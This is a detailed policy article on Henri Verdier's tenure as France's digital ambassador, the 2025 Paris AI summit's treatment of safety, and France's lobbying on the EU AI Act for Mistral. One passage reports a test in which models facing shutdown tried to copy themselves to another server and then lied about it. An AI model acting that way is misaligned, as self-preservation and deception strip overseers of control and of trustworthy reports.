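# Criticism of Henri Verdier and French AI diplomacy

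## Verdier's post, his views and who decided French AI policy

Henri Verdier, a French entrepreneur and former senior official, was France's digital ambassador from 2018 to 2025, representing the country on internet, cyber and AI questions. He also led one of the five themes of the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 (the Paris summit), which France co-chaired with India.

French AI diplomacy in those years drew criticism on three counts. Safety advocates, the researchers and organisations who want governments to prioritise severe risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), object that the Paris summit pushed those risks aside. Other critics accuse France of shielding its own AI companies from European regulation. Others say that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which France, Canada and other countries launched in 2020, achieved little. Most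 critics name France, President Emmanuel Macron or Anne Bouverot, the summit's chief envoy, rather than Verdier. Whether their objections also apply to him depends on what he had the power to decide and what he argued for.

### From open data to diplomacy

Verdier came to diplomacy from business and public data. *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a note on the ambassador's post by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, traces his career. He studied at the École normale supérieure, worked on innovation at the media group Lagardère and co-founded MFG Labs, a data consultancy. In 2013 he took over Etalab, the government office that opens up state data, and in 2014 he became the state's chief data officer. He later ran the government IT directorate. The Open Government Partnership's short biography, *Henri Verdier*, highlights his work at Etalab on data.gouv.fr, the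 national open-data portal.

The government appointed Verdier ambassador by a decree of 24 October 2018, and he took up the post on 15 December. He left in 2025 and now heads the Inria Foundation, part of France's national research institute for computer science.

Clara Chappaz, who was minister for AI and digital affairs until October 2025, succeeded Verdier by a decree of 10 December 2025, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*. Her title covered "digital affairs and artificial intelligence", a change that Renaissance Numérique had advised against in July because it feared this would narrow a broad post to AI alone. She held the post for less than nine months. On 24 August 2026 the government appointed Adrien Abecassis, director of policy initiatives at the Paris Peace Forum, to replace her, as Satellifacts reported in *Adrien Abecassis* (2026).

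### What a digital ambassador could decide

The foreign ministry's *Rapport d'activité 2019* describes the ambassador's job as coordinating the drafting of French positions on international digital questions and defending them before foreign governments, companies and other bodies. Verdier did not have final authority over either task and had to consult closely with about ten other parts of the state, including the secretariat for European affairs, the cybersecurity agency, the minister for digital affairs and the ministries of the economy, the interior and the armed forces.

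Verdier had limited resources. He began with a team of three, and in 2019 he made 35 trips abroad and spoke at or took part in 36 conferences. By June 2025 the office had seven full-time equivalents, including the ambassador, an apprentice and an intern. Denmark, a far smaller country, had twelve people in Copenhagen doing the same kind of work, plus a branch in Silicon Valley.

AI was one of five fields in Verdier's instructions. In 2019 he led the ministry's contribution to a Council of Europe committee on AI and followed the GPAI negotiations through to a launch event that October. The ministry said only that he was "associated" with GPAI, not that he was its architect.

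Another of the five fields was the influence and attractiveness of French digital companies. Renaissance Numérique explains that this included helping them indirectly, by ensuring that existing and future standards did not harm their interests. So Verdier was carrying out his instructions when he spoke up for French industry, whatever his own views were. This duty is relevant to the charge that France protected its national champions (domestic companies that a government promotes to compete in world markets), but it is not evidence that he negotiated the EU's AI Act.

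The think tank judged Verdier, one of some twenty ambassadors for particular themes, "very marginal" in influence and resources within the ministry. It said that other directorates only half listened to him and that some services bypassed him on cybersecurity and information manipulation. In the same note, however, it reported that officials knew his public statements committed France and gradually learned to work with him before he made them. This suggests that he had some influence over how France presented its positions but much less over their substance.

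Renaissance Numérique was arguing for a stronger post, so it had reason to emphasise the weakness of the existing one. It was also well placed to judge it, because one contributor to the note, Julien Nocetti, had been a digital adviser in the foreign ministry's policy-planning centre.

### Who held power over AI

Macron decided to hold the Paris summit, as Bouverot told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Bouverot, who had earlier co-chaired France's national commission on AI, prepared the summit as the president's special envoy. She told the deputies that the summit had an economic aim alongside its diplomatic one: to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

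The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes who coordinated the summit's work. Five theme envoys coordinated the working groups. A steering committee with representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions met five times and set the groups' general direction. The foreign ministry coordinated other French ministries' contributions. Verdier was the envoy for global governance, but he shared leadership of that theme with India, which co-chaired the working group.

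Safety came under a different theme, "Trusted AI", whose envoy was Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency. The organisers called safety and security "central to trust" in their press kit and presented the theme as a continuation of the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The Bletchley summit, held in Britain in November 2023, was the first of the series and was about AI safety. Poupard's group brought together more than 20 states, about 50 civil-society organisations and around 30 companies. Its programme covered cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, information manipulation and discrimination, and it was to review the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made.

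Criticism of how the summit handled frontier AI therefore concerns the president's team, which set the priorities, and the trust theme, which covered the subject. Verdier was in charge of neither. Sana de Courcelles led the theme on the future of work, Martin Tisné the one on public-interest AI (open data, models and tools built for common use) and Roxanne Varza the one on innovation and culture.

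The economy ministry was responsible for industrial policy and for applying European law. Chappaz, then a minister under its authority, answered deputies' questions about the summit on 18 March 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), she also promised to ensure that France applied the AI Act in a balanced way that favoured innovation. Verdier had described the same division of labour in October 2020, when he told deputies that his work on economic diplomacy went through the economy ministry, which also represented France in the OECD's talks on digital taxation. The foreign affairs committee called Bouverot before the summit and Chappaz after it, and Verdier was on neither panel.

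Macron also has his own advisers on the subject. FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) reported that Chappaz became one of them after she left the ambassador's post, with a brief for investment, digital affairs and AI. Renaissance Numérique observed that the presidency had taken the lead in large digital conferences since 2017. The think tank welcomed this but found that it reduced the ambassador's influence, and it described running the governance group as Verdier's main task at the summit. It recommended a privileged channel between the ambassador and the presidency, and a formal link with the new national council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, which Bouverot and Poupard co-chair, suggesting that such links were not already working well.

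### What Verdier argued for

Verdier stated his views on AI risk publicly before, during and after the summit. They are closer to the French position than to the safety advocates'.

Verdier gave his plainest answer on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, on 14 May 2024, in an interview for Polytechnique Insights' *Are we moving towards global regulation of AI?* (2024). He named this fear first and said that he did not see it as a real possibility, "at least not with the models that are being developed right now", which leaves open what he would think of later models. He also noted that the Bletchley summit had dwelt on existential risk and that the conversation was now turning to matters such as work and intellectual property, and he did not object to the change.

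The Irish news site The Journal reported a similar view in *World needs global regulation to manage Artificial Intelligence spread, French expert says*, published no later than November 2024. Verdier called it an oversimplification to approach AI merely as an existential risk, a view one can hold while still taking that risk seriously.

Verdier worried most about monopoly. He told Polytechnique Insights that the economy, society and the media could come to depend on a few companies that nobody can regulate, and he called this a question of democracy. He wanted public money to fund open-source models and other digital commons, so that people could innovate without asking permission. This was consistent with the five years he had spent opening up government data, and with his defence of French "strategic autonomy" at the National Assembly on 15 October 2020. By this he meant the ability to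 make one's own choices on privacy, industrial policy and cybersecurity, and to bar certain suppliers. He insisted that this was neither protectionist nor hegemonic.

Verdier wanted an international framework for AI soon, but he also wanted few new rules, and the two aims are slightly at odds. He argued that countries had left social networks unregulated and then found the companies too large to steer, and that no country would accept "unilateral disarmament" by restricting AI alone. But he thought that Europe's data-protection law, the liability of publishers and two or three other existing texts might be enough. He told The Journal that rules should be "smart and small", and contrasted a seven-page agreement on the Suez Canal with a Channel Tunnel treaty that he put at 7,000 pages. That is a reasonable complaint about drafting, but it leaves unsettled who would test a frontier model for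 dangerous abilities, or with what authority. He did count transparency towards expert auditors among the principles on which agreement was forming.

The governance text in the AI Action Summit's press kit, from February 2025, appears under Verdier's name, though only the opening quotation is certainly his. In it, he called for a "collective and inclusive governance architecture to address all the challenges of the technology". The rest of the text describes world AI governance as piecemeal. It lists twelve questions that AI raises, starting with safety and including competition, cultural diversity, military use and sovereignty. It describes the Bletchley summit as one of several parallel initiatives that governments and companies had started without coordination. By the organisers' count, only seven countries took part in all the major initiatives, and 119 took part in none. The organisers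 concluded that no single initiative was the answer and that the existing ones, such as GPAI, needed coordinating.

This text treats exclusion as the main fault of the existing system, though it does not deny severe risks. A safety advocate would more likely point to the lack of binding limits on the companies that build the most capable models. The two complaints overlap, since the organisers also regretted that companies made strict-sounding commitments that no competent institution could check.

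In 2026, after leaving government, Verdier returned to the subject in *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, an Open Government Partnership essay he wrote the week after a G7 meeting. (The partnership is an alliance of governments and civil-society groups that promotes transparency.) He wrote that discussions of "AI safety" have often concentrated on unknown existential risks of the future while neglecting present harms. His examples were Robodebt, the Australian scandal over automated welfare debts; the algorithm that marked British A-levels; and a Dutch system for detecting fraud. In each case, the state had deployed a system without independent oversight or a proper means of appeal. Behind these cases he saw a larger danger in the concentration of power, without checks and balances, among a few companies and investors. He judged that governments had agreed on principles but done almost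 nothing to change Silicon Valley's course. He thought even European laws such as the AI Act missed the essential point, that citizens should decide together what AI is for.

In the essay, Verdier argued about where attention should go. He did not say how likely he now thought an existential catastrophe to be, so the essay neither repeats nor withdraws the judgement of May 2024. Nor did he show that work on future risks had taken anything away from work on present ones. The three scandals he cited are failures of public administration, and changing how much people talked about extinction would probably not have prevented them. His better argument is that safeguards have to come early, because changing course becomes far harder once a government has bought its systems and tied itself to suppliers. A safety advocate could use nearly the same words to argue for acting on severe risks before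 anyone has observed them.

### What others have said of him

Few published assessments judge Verdier by name. The most considered, by Renaissance Numérique, credited him with giving French digital diplomacy a face and a presence in many forums, from the United Nations to informal partnerships. It blamed the post's weaknesses on thin resources, an unsettled status and divisions between ministries, not on Verdier himself. In 2021, the trade publication Contexte introduced him to its readers as "a geek" at the foreign ministry, a label that set him apart from his predecessor, the career official David Martinon.

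No safety advocate is known to have attacked Verdier by name. This is weak evidence that they approved of him, because a sharp remark in an online forum or a campaign group's newsletter would be easy to miss, and critics of the summit had more prominent people to address.

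## The Paris summit and the charge that France sidelined AI safety

Safety advocates judged the Paris summit, the third in its series, against the Bletchley summit and the smaller one South Korea hosted in May 2024.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Laura Caroli compared the three meetings in CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* (2025), written for a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, listed what each had produced. The main differences are these:

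| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Agenda | Severe risks from frontier AI | Safety, with innovation and inclusivity added | Five themes, with safety under "Trusted AI" |
| Attendance | About 100 people from 30 countries | A "mini-summit", with leaders meeting online | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries |
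| Company commitments | A few firms offer governments early access to models for testing | 16 firms promise safety frameworks | No new commitments on frontier AI in the final text |
| Leaders' declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 57 states and various organisations |

At the first summit, at Bletchley, governments including France's recognised risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". At the second, in Seoul, governments agreed to work out at what point a frontier model's abilities would pose a severe risk if nobody took precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the third summit, in Paris. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks by then, setting out how they would identify and manage such risks.

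According to CSIS, many of the companies kept that promise, but none presented its framework at the summit. They used the stage to show new products instead. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of the French safety organisation SaferAI complained that the programme left no place for this follow-up. The organisers had planned for the trust group to review the companies' commitments, so by leaving this out they retreated from their own plan as well as from the Seoul programme.

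### What the declaration contains

The leaders' *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the AI Action Summit, has six numbered paragraphs. It uses "safe" or "safety" six times, twice in strings of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Only the fifth paragraph deals directly with safety. In it, the signatories called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", the only risk the text names. The statement does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or the Seoul thresholds.

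Hersey (2025) quoted an earlier, firmer draft in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex. That draft promised "clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the companies' commitments. Hersey also reported that the negotiators had dropped the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models. In *Leaked* (2025), the AI policy newsletter Transformer published a draft dated 30 January that already had the weaker wording and is almost identical to the final text.

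Reports of how many countries signed range from 57 to 61. The Élysée's 11 February list has 58 entries for states but includes Estonia twice, which leaves 57. Seven international bodies and eight other organisations, among them the AI company Hugging Face, bring the total to 72. Some of the higher counts include regional blocs. The Élysée had also told Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

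China signed, while the United States and Britain did not. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye are also missing from the list of signatories, though this does not prove that they refused. All four had nominated experts to the international safety report that came out of the Bletchley summit.

### The charge

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the sharpest criticism of the summit. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), he wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present new security threats or AI companies' safety frameworks had to find rooms in hotels around Paris at short notice. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

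The treatment of that report mattered because the report was the series' main scientific product. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sets out what was known about the abilities and dangers of general-purpose AI. Bengio worked on it with 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, and they published it only weeks before the summit so that the leaders could use it.

Other critics focused on the declaration. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, called its silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,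 called the summit a "missed opportunity". Safety was only part of his complaint, as he also wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI and to prepare for economic upheaval.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer both wrote as supporters of the Bletchley agenda, but CSIS, which had less at stake, largely supports their account. Caroli counted around 100 side events over some ten days and found lively discussion of frontier risks there, far from the main stage. The French government organised some of the side events itself, and one of the summit's themes was nominally devoted to trust. "Excised" is therefore too strong a word for the summit as a whole, though it fits the main stage and the declaration much better.

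### The French reply

Bouverot defended the change of agenda before the summit began. She told an interviewer that the programme did not cover AI escaping human control because there was "no evidence of that risk today". Safety would remain one of five themes, although nobody could attend every session because they ran in parallel. She recalled that Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, which she called "a bit of a science fiction moment".

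Her critics merged these remarks. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", but she had used the phrase to describe the mood of 2023. She used it again at the opening ceremony on 10 February, saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of AI applications, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). The quoted sentence does not mention existential risk, but Ó hÉigeartaigh took the opening address to mean that delegates could dismiss such risk as science fiction. Banners that Campos and Touzet saw in the main hall, which read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", encouraged this reading. The critics' inference about her attitude was fair, but they presented it as something she had said outright.

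Bouverot's claim about evidence is easier to fault. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research had reported that leading models, placed in an invented scenario where they faced shutdown, sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server and later lied about it. Such tests are evidence, although they do not show that a model could escape in ordinary use, and experts who contributed to the safety report disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Bouverot could have defended the narrower claim that nobody had yet seen loss of control outside an experiment.

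This reflects a disagreement about when governments should act. Bouverot wanted the summit to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Bengio supported her aim of spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, but he argued that the possible harm from losing control of AI was grave enough to justify precautions before scientists agreed. If he is right, the lack of consensus is a reason to put loss of control on the agenda.

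Other French officials used language much closer to Bengio's. Chappaz, then minister for AI, wrote a foreword to his report with her British counterpart, Peter Kyle. They presented the Paris summit as a continuation of Bletchley and Seoul and wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". France had also nominated a member of the report's expert panel. The government had therefore endorsed the report in January, a month before the summit, where it gave the report little attention.

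Chappaz defended the results before the deputies in March. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* records that she called the summit an immense success and a moment of collective pride. She said it had strengthened the world's commitment to ethical and transparent AI through a common declaration meant to govern the use of algorithms in sensitive fields. If she meant the leaders' declaration, her description was wrong, because that text contains no such rules.

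She had a better case on two new institutions. The first was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI meant to pay for open models and the tools to build them. She put its initial funds at 400 million euros. The declaration lists nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, as founding members of the related public-interest platform. According to Transformer, a leaked slide deck listed "trust and safety tooling" among the foundation's planned projects. Current AI is a counterexample to the complaint that the summit produced nothing concrete, and it fits Verdier's long-standing preference for digital commons. It does little to address worries about the most capable models, which a handful of private companies build.

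The second was INESIA, France's national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which the government created just before the summit. Chappaz said it pooled the work of existing bodies, such as Inria, and avoided the cost of a new structure. When a deputy asked what resources it would have, and whether it would be just a small observatory, she gave no figure. By comparison, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030. INESIA shows that the French state took testing seriously enough to organise it, but perhaps was not willing to spend much on it.

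### How much was Washington's doing

One possible defence of France is that the Trump administration left it no choice. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the declaration leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. Torchio listed the same three objections without giving a source, so both accounts may come from a single newspaper story.

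Even if the story is accurate, it cannot explain the summit's agenda, because the governments at Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before Trump's election. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues cited the new name as a sign that France was prioritizing other goals, above all innovation, over safety.

American pressure does not explain the declaration very well either. The draft of 30 January did not mention existential risk, while the environment and the United Nations appear in both the draft and the final text. If American officials did demand that all three be left out, the French organisers refused on the two that touched their own priorities, and the United States did not sign. France had shown little wish to include existential risk, though American officials may have raised the subject before 30 January, ten days after Trump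 took office, and reinforced the French choice to leave it out.

The change in American policy made a strong safety agreement less likely. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and others had underestimated how fast political priorities were shifting, and he praised France for bringing both the United States and China to the table. A French host more committed to Bletchley's aims could have given the safety report a proper session and invited the companies to present their frameworks, but it could not have made the United States sign.

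### Britain's refusal and Verdier's theme

Britain's refusal is more awkward for Verdier because it concerned global governance, his own theme. The prime minister's spokesman said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and dealt too little with national security. The Times printed the statement in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* (2025).

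Observers disagreed about how sincere Britain's stated reason was. Campos and Touzet took it as a sign that Britain might defend Bletchley's legacy. The Times thought that Downing Street had sided with Washington, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, struggled to identify anything in the text that the government opposed. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had already advised Britain to consider staying out if the Americans did. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it was not boycotting French initiatives in general. It probably meant its criticism of the text, but that may not have been the deciding reason.

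The criticism was fair, and some of the evidence comes from Verdier's own working group. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Verdier and his Indian co-chair, Singh, reported that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups had met over seven months. The group mapped the questions that AI governance has to cover and looked for gaps and overlaps. The co-chairs called its discussions of how different countries' standards and policies might fit together "inconclusive". The group did not properly debate whether the world needed an overall system of governance, though the co-chairs thought one was needed.

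The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives but did not publish it. The review relied on what the organisations said about themselves, and the rapporteurs felt they lacked the means and the legitimacy to check it. That was honest, but after seven months it left governments without a public document to act on. On 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduced the draft, which includes a line about mapping AI governance. In the final declaration, the signatories only took note of "efforts and discussions" elsewhere.

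Verdier's statement is stronger and more direct on safety than the leaders' declaration. He and Singh warned that a frenetic race could become a "race to the bottom" in which developers lost sight of "the fundamental requirements of safety". The co-chairs proposed no limits on frontier models, and safety was again one item in a long list, but they named the danger that worries safety advocates most. Critics can fairly blame Verdier in part for the vagueness on governance, but there is no sign that he kept safety out of the leaders' text.

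### Critics with other priorities

Some critics thought the summit had neglected the harms AI was already causing. Claire Fernandez, director of the digital-rights network EDRi, told Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" harms to people and the environment and that Macron had pushed investment and deregulation. "Completely" goes too far, since the declaration welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and proposed a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a group that works on AI governance, called the energy observatory an important step forward. But observatories only gather information, and the signatories did not commit to reducing any of the harms that the observatories would measure.

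This complaint weakens a common defence of the French agenda, that it moved attention from speculative dangers to real ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose main concern was severe future risk, also found the discussion of current harms "notably muted". Investment gained most from the change. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and French start-ups were prominent at the event.

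Others welcomed the broader agenda. In *The Paris AI Summit* (2025), written for Oxford's AI ethics institute, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green approved of the move away from a rhetoric of "AI safety" centred on existential threats, and preferred the declaration's attention to human rights, sustainability and work. They also pointed out that large technology companies often call for safety rules that would keep smaller competitors out, and they valued the declaration's aim of avoiding market concentration. Verdier shared that concern about corporate power. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, went further, calling the summit a success because it ended Bletchley's focus on risk.

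These are reasonable arguments for adding subjects to the agenda, but they do not explain why a summit with more than 1,000 participants and five themes left a report endorsed by the host government off its main stage. Even the Oxford authors, who liked the declaration, called the summit a missed opportunity, though their reason was that the leading democracies had failed to agree on regulation.

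### After Verdier

The shift in the summit series outlasted Verdier's time in office. India hosted the next meeting in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, again without "safety" in the name. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against trying to steer the summits back to Bletchley's aims. He thought combining extreme risks, social harms and economic growth in one meeting would weaken the work on all of them, and he wanted a separate process for the most advanced models.

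French diplomacy later moved some way back towards safety. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, with a leaders' summit at Évian in June, and one of its announced priorities for the digital ministers was to work towards an international consensus on AI safety. In *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* (2026), published before the ministers met in Paris on 29 May, the French safety centre CeSIA welcomed this as an opening. It noted that Anthropic had by then withheld a model, Mythos, because it could carry out cyberattacks, and that even the White House was considering government approval of models before release. The G7 priority is only a statement of intent, but the organisers of the Paris summit had not put AI safety at the top of their own agenda.

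CeSIA also argued that the French public wanted more caution than Macron did. In an OpinionWay poll it commissioned, 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62% chose "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% "performance and innovation". Three quarters feared a loss of control over some AI systems, and 78% worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons.

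CeSIA campaigns on the issue, and its article gives neither the sample size nor the full wording of the questions. The article described the public as united against acceleration, but half of the respondents chose neither speeding up nor a sharp slowdown. The question about priorities grouped safety with rights and ethics, so its results do not measure how many people would rank extreme risks above discrimination or privacy. The answers on loss of control are more informative because they concern the risk that Bouverot had left off the programme.

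## Mistral, the EU AI Act and the charge of protecting national champions

Three former Google and Meta researchers started Mistral AI in Paris in the spring of 2023. By December, investors had valued it at about two billion euros, and Macron was citing it as an example of French genius. Critics accuse France of trying to weaken the EU's AI Act on Mistral's behalf, and of later using the Paris summit to advertise the company.

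The dispute over the Act concerned its rules for the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission's original proposal regulated AI by use, with stricter duties for riskier purposes. Negotiators turned to the models themselves after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. At the time most people called them foundation models, but the final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models", meaning models usable for many tasks.

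### The joint paper of November 2023

France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper on 18 November 2023, in the last weeks of the AI Act negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments accepted that Europe needed a comprehensive law on AI. But they opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

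The only mandatory element was a model card, a document in which each developer would describe how its model works and where it fails. The governments suggested that the card could cover the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted output. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. If developers kept breaking the transparency rules after an observation period, the authorities could introduce penalties, but only after further analysis and an impact assessment. The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", under which the strongest models would carry extra duties.

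Fortune (2023) explained that under the paper's proposal the law would cover ChatGPT, for example, but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. The paper would therefore have freed American companies from the same duties as Mistral. That does not refute the charge of favouritism, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. Fortune thought the motives were domestic, citing Mistral's lobbying and the German government's enthusiasm for the start-up Aleph Alpha. The governments wrote that they wanted "European players" to emerge in the global race, though they named no company.

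The French president and Mistral were using the same argument that week. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a foundation model to the programming language C. He argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate C just because someone could write malware in it. The next day Macron told a start-up event that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", as reported in Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). The joint paper, which contained the same distinction, followed a day later. The timing shows how closely the company and the government agreed, but not who persuaded whom. The distinction also predated Mistral, since the Commission had based its first proposal on it.

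Officials from the European Parliament had already walked out of the talks over the attempt to change the approach, according to Brussels Signal (2023). Amnesty International urged the three governments not to undermine the Act, and its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023).

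### What France won and lost

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on Friday 8 December, and Macron criticised it in Toulouse the following Monday. In Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023), he appears to reject regulation itself. The longer extract from his remarks in the Slovenian magazine Računalniške novice shows a narrower objection, that if Europe regulated faster and more strictly than its main competitors, it would end up with rules for things it no longer invented or produced.

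He had reason to be disappointed. The law, as the Commission describes it in the European Commission's *General FAQ* and in its later guidelines, departs from the joint paper on most points:

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | A model card | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
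| Extra duties for the strongest models | None | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Role of codes | The main instrument | One way to show compliance with the law |
| Penalties | None at first, possible later | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Some of the final rules still resemble what the three governments had asked for. Developers can rely on a code of practice, and the Commission could not fine anyone in the first year, from August 2025 to August 2026. Developers of open-source models are also exempt from the documentation duties if they earn no money from the model and it is not in the upper tier. France had argued for lighter treatment, but Mistral, which released many of its models openly, stood to benefit.

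### The compute threshold and Mistral's models

The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model does not have such abilities. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier.

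A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and six. The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. As an illustration, take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

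6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

That is about 1/120 of the threshold and slightly below 10^23, the European Commission's rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. The formula also reproduces an example from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As PPC Land reported it, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

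Mistral's larger models may exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 operations for Mistral Large, released in February 2024, and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, the same as its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch rates both figures as low-precision. It derived the first from the cost of training and a cloud company's prices, and the European Commission (2025) accepts an error of 30% even in developers' own estimates, so a result only 10% above the threshold is weak evidence that Mistral Large exceeded it. Mistral Large 2 is more likely to have done so. The rule therefore probably applies to Mistral, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

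It is harder to work out whether the newer Mistral Large 3 crosses the line. It has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. If only the active parameters are counted, the formula puts it over the line at about 41 trillion training tokens. Mistral AI trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would need a little over three months to reach 10^25 if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists no paper or datasheet for the model, so outsiders can only estimate its training compute.

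The threshold suited Mistral in December 2023, when its public models were small, but less than three months later the company released a model near it. Epoch had identified 33 models above the 10^25 threshold by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Commission has a duty to adjust the threshold as technology changes. If it doesn't, the upper tier will no longer single out frontier models.

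### Cédric O's two roles

The most personal part of the charge concerns Cédric O, who advised Macron on the digital economy from 2017 and was minister for digital affairs from 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. He was therefore working for Mistral throughout the fight over foundation models. In the French Senate, the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the AI Act, PYMNTS reported.

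O answered a similar accusation under oath on 13 May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position had shifted as he moved from the government to Mistral. O replied that she was confusing the AI Act with two earlier laws, on digital services and digital markets, which he had finished negotiating as minister. Talks on the AI Act had begun while he was minister, but the provisions he publicly attacked appeared only in September 2023. He insisted that his views had not changed at all.

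He left office six months before ChatGPT appeared, so the dates support him on the narrow point. His consistency is a weaker defence against the charge of a conflict of interest, because a former minister can sincerely hold a view and still profit from it, and can reach old colleagues more easily than other lobbyists. France's Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique vets the private work of former ministers, but neither Chatelain nor the inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, cited a ruling by it at the hearing.

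O also objected to the compute threshold. He thought it senseless to regulate a model's power regardless of whether people used it to study clouds, develop medicines or recommend cat videos. He would accept heavy obligations for risky fields, or for companies with very many users. He said that Mistral could afford the paperwork but that small AI companies had to spend their money on lawyers.

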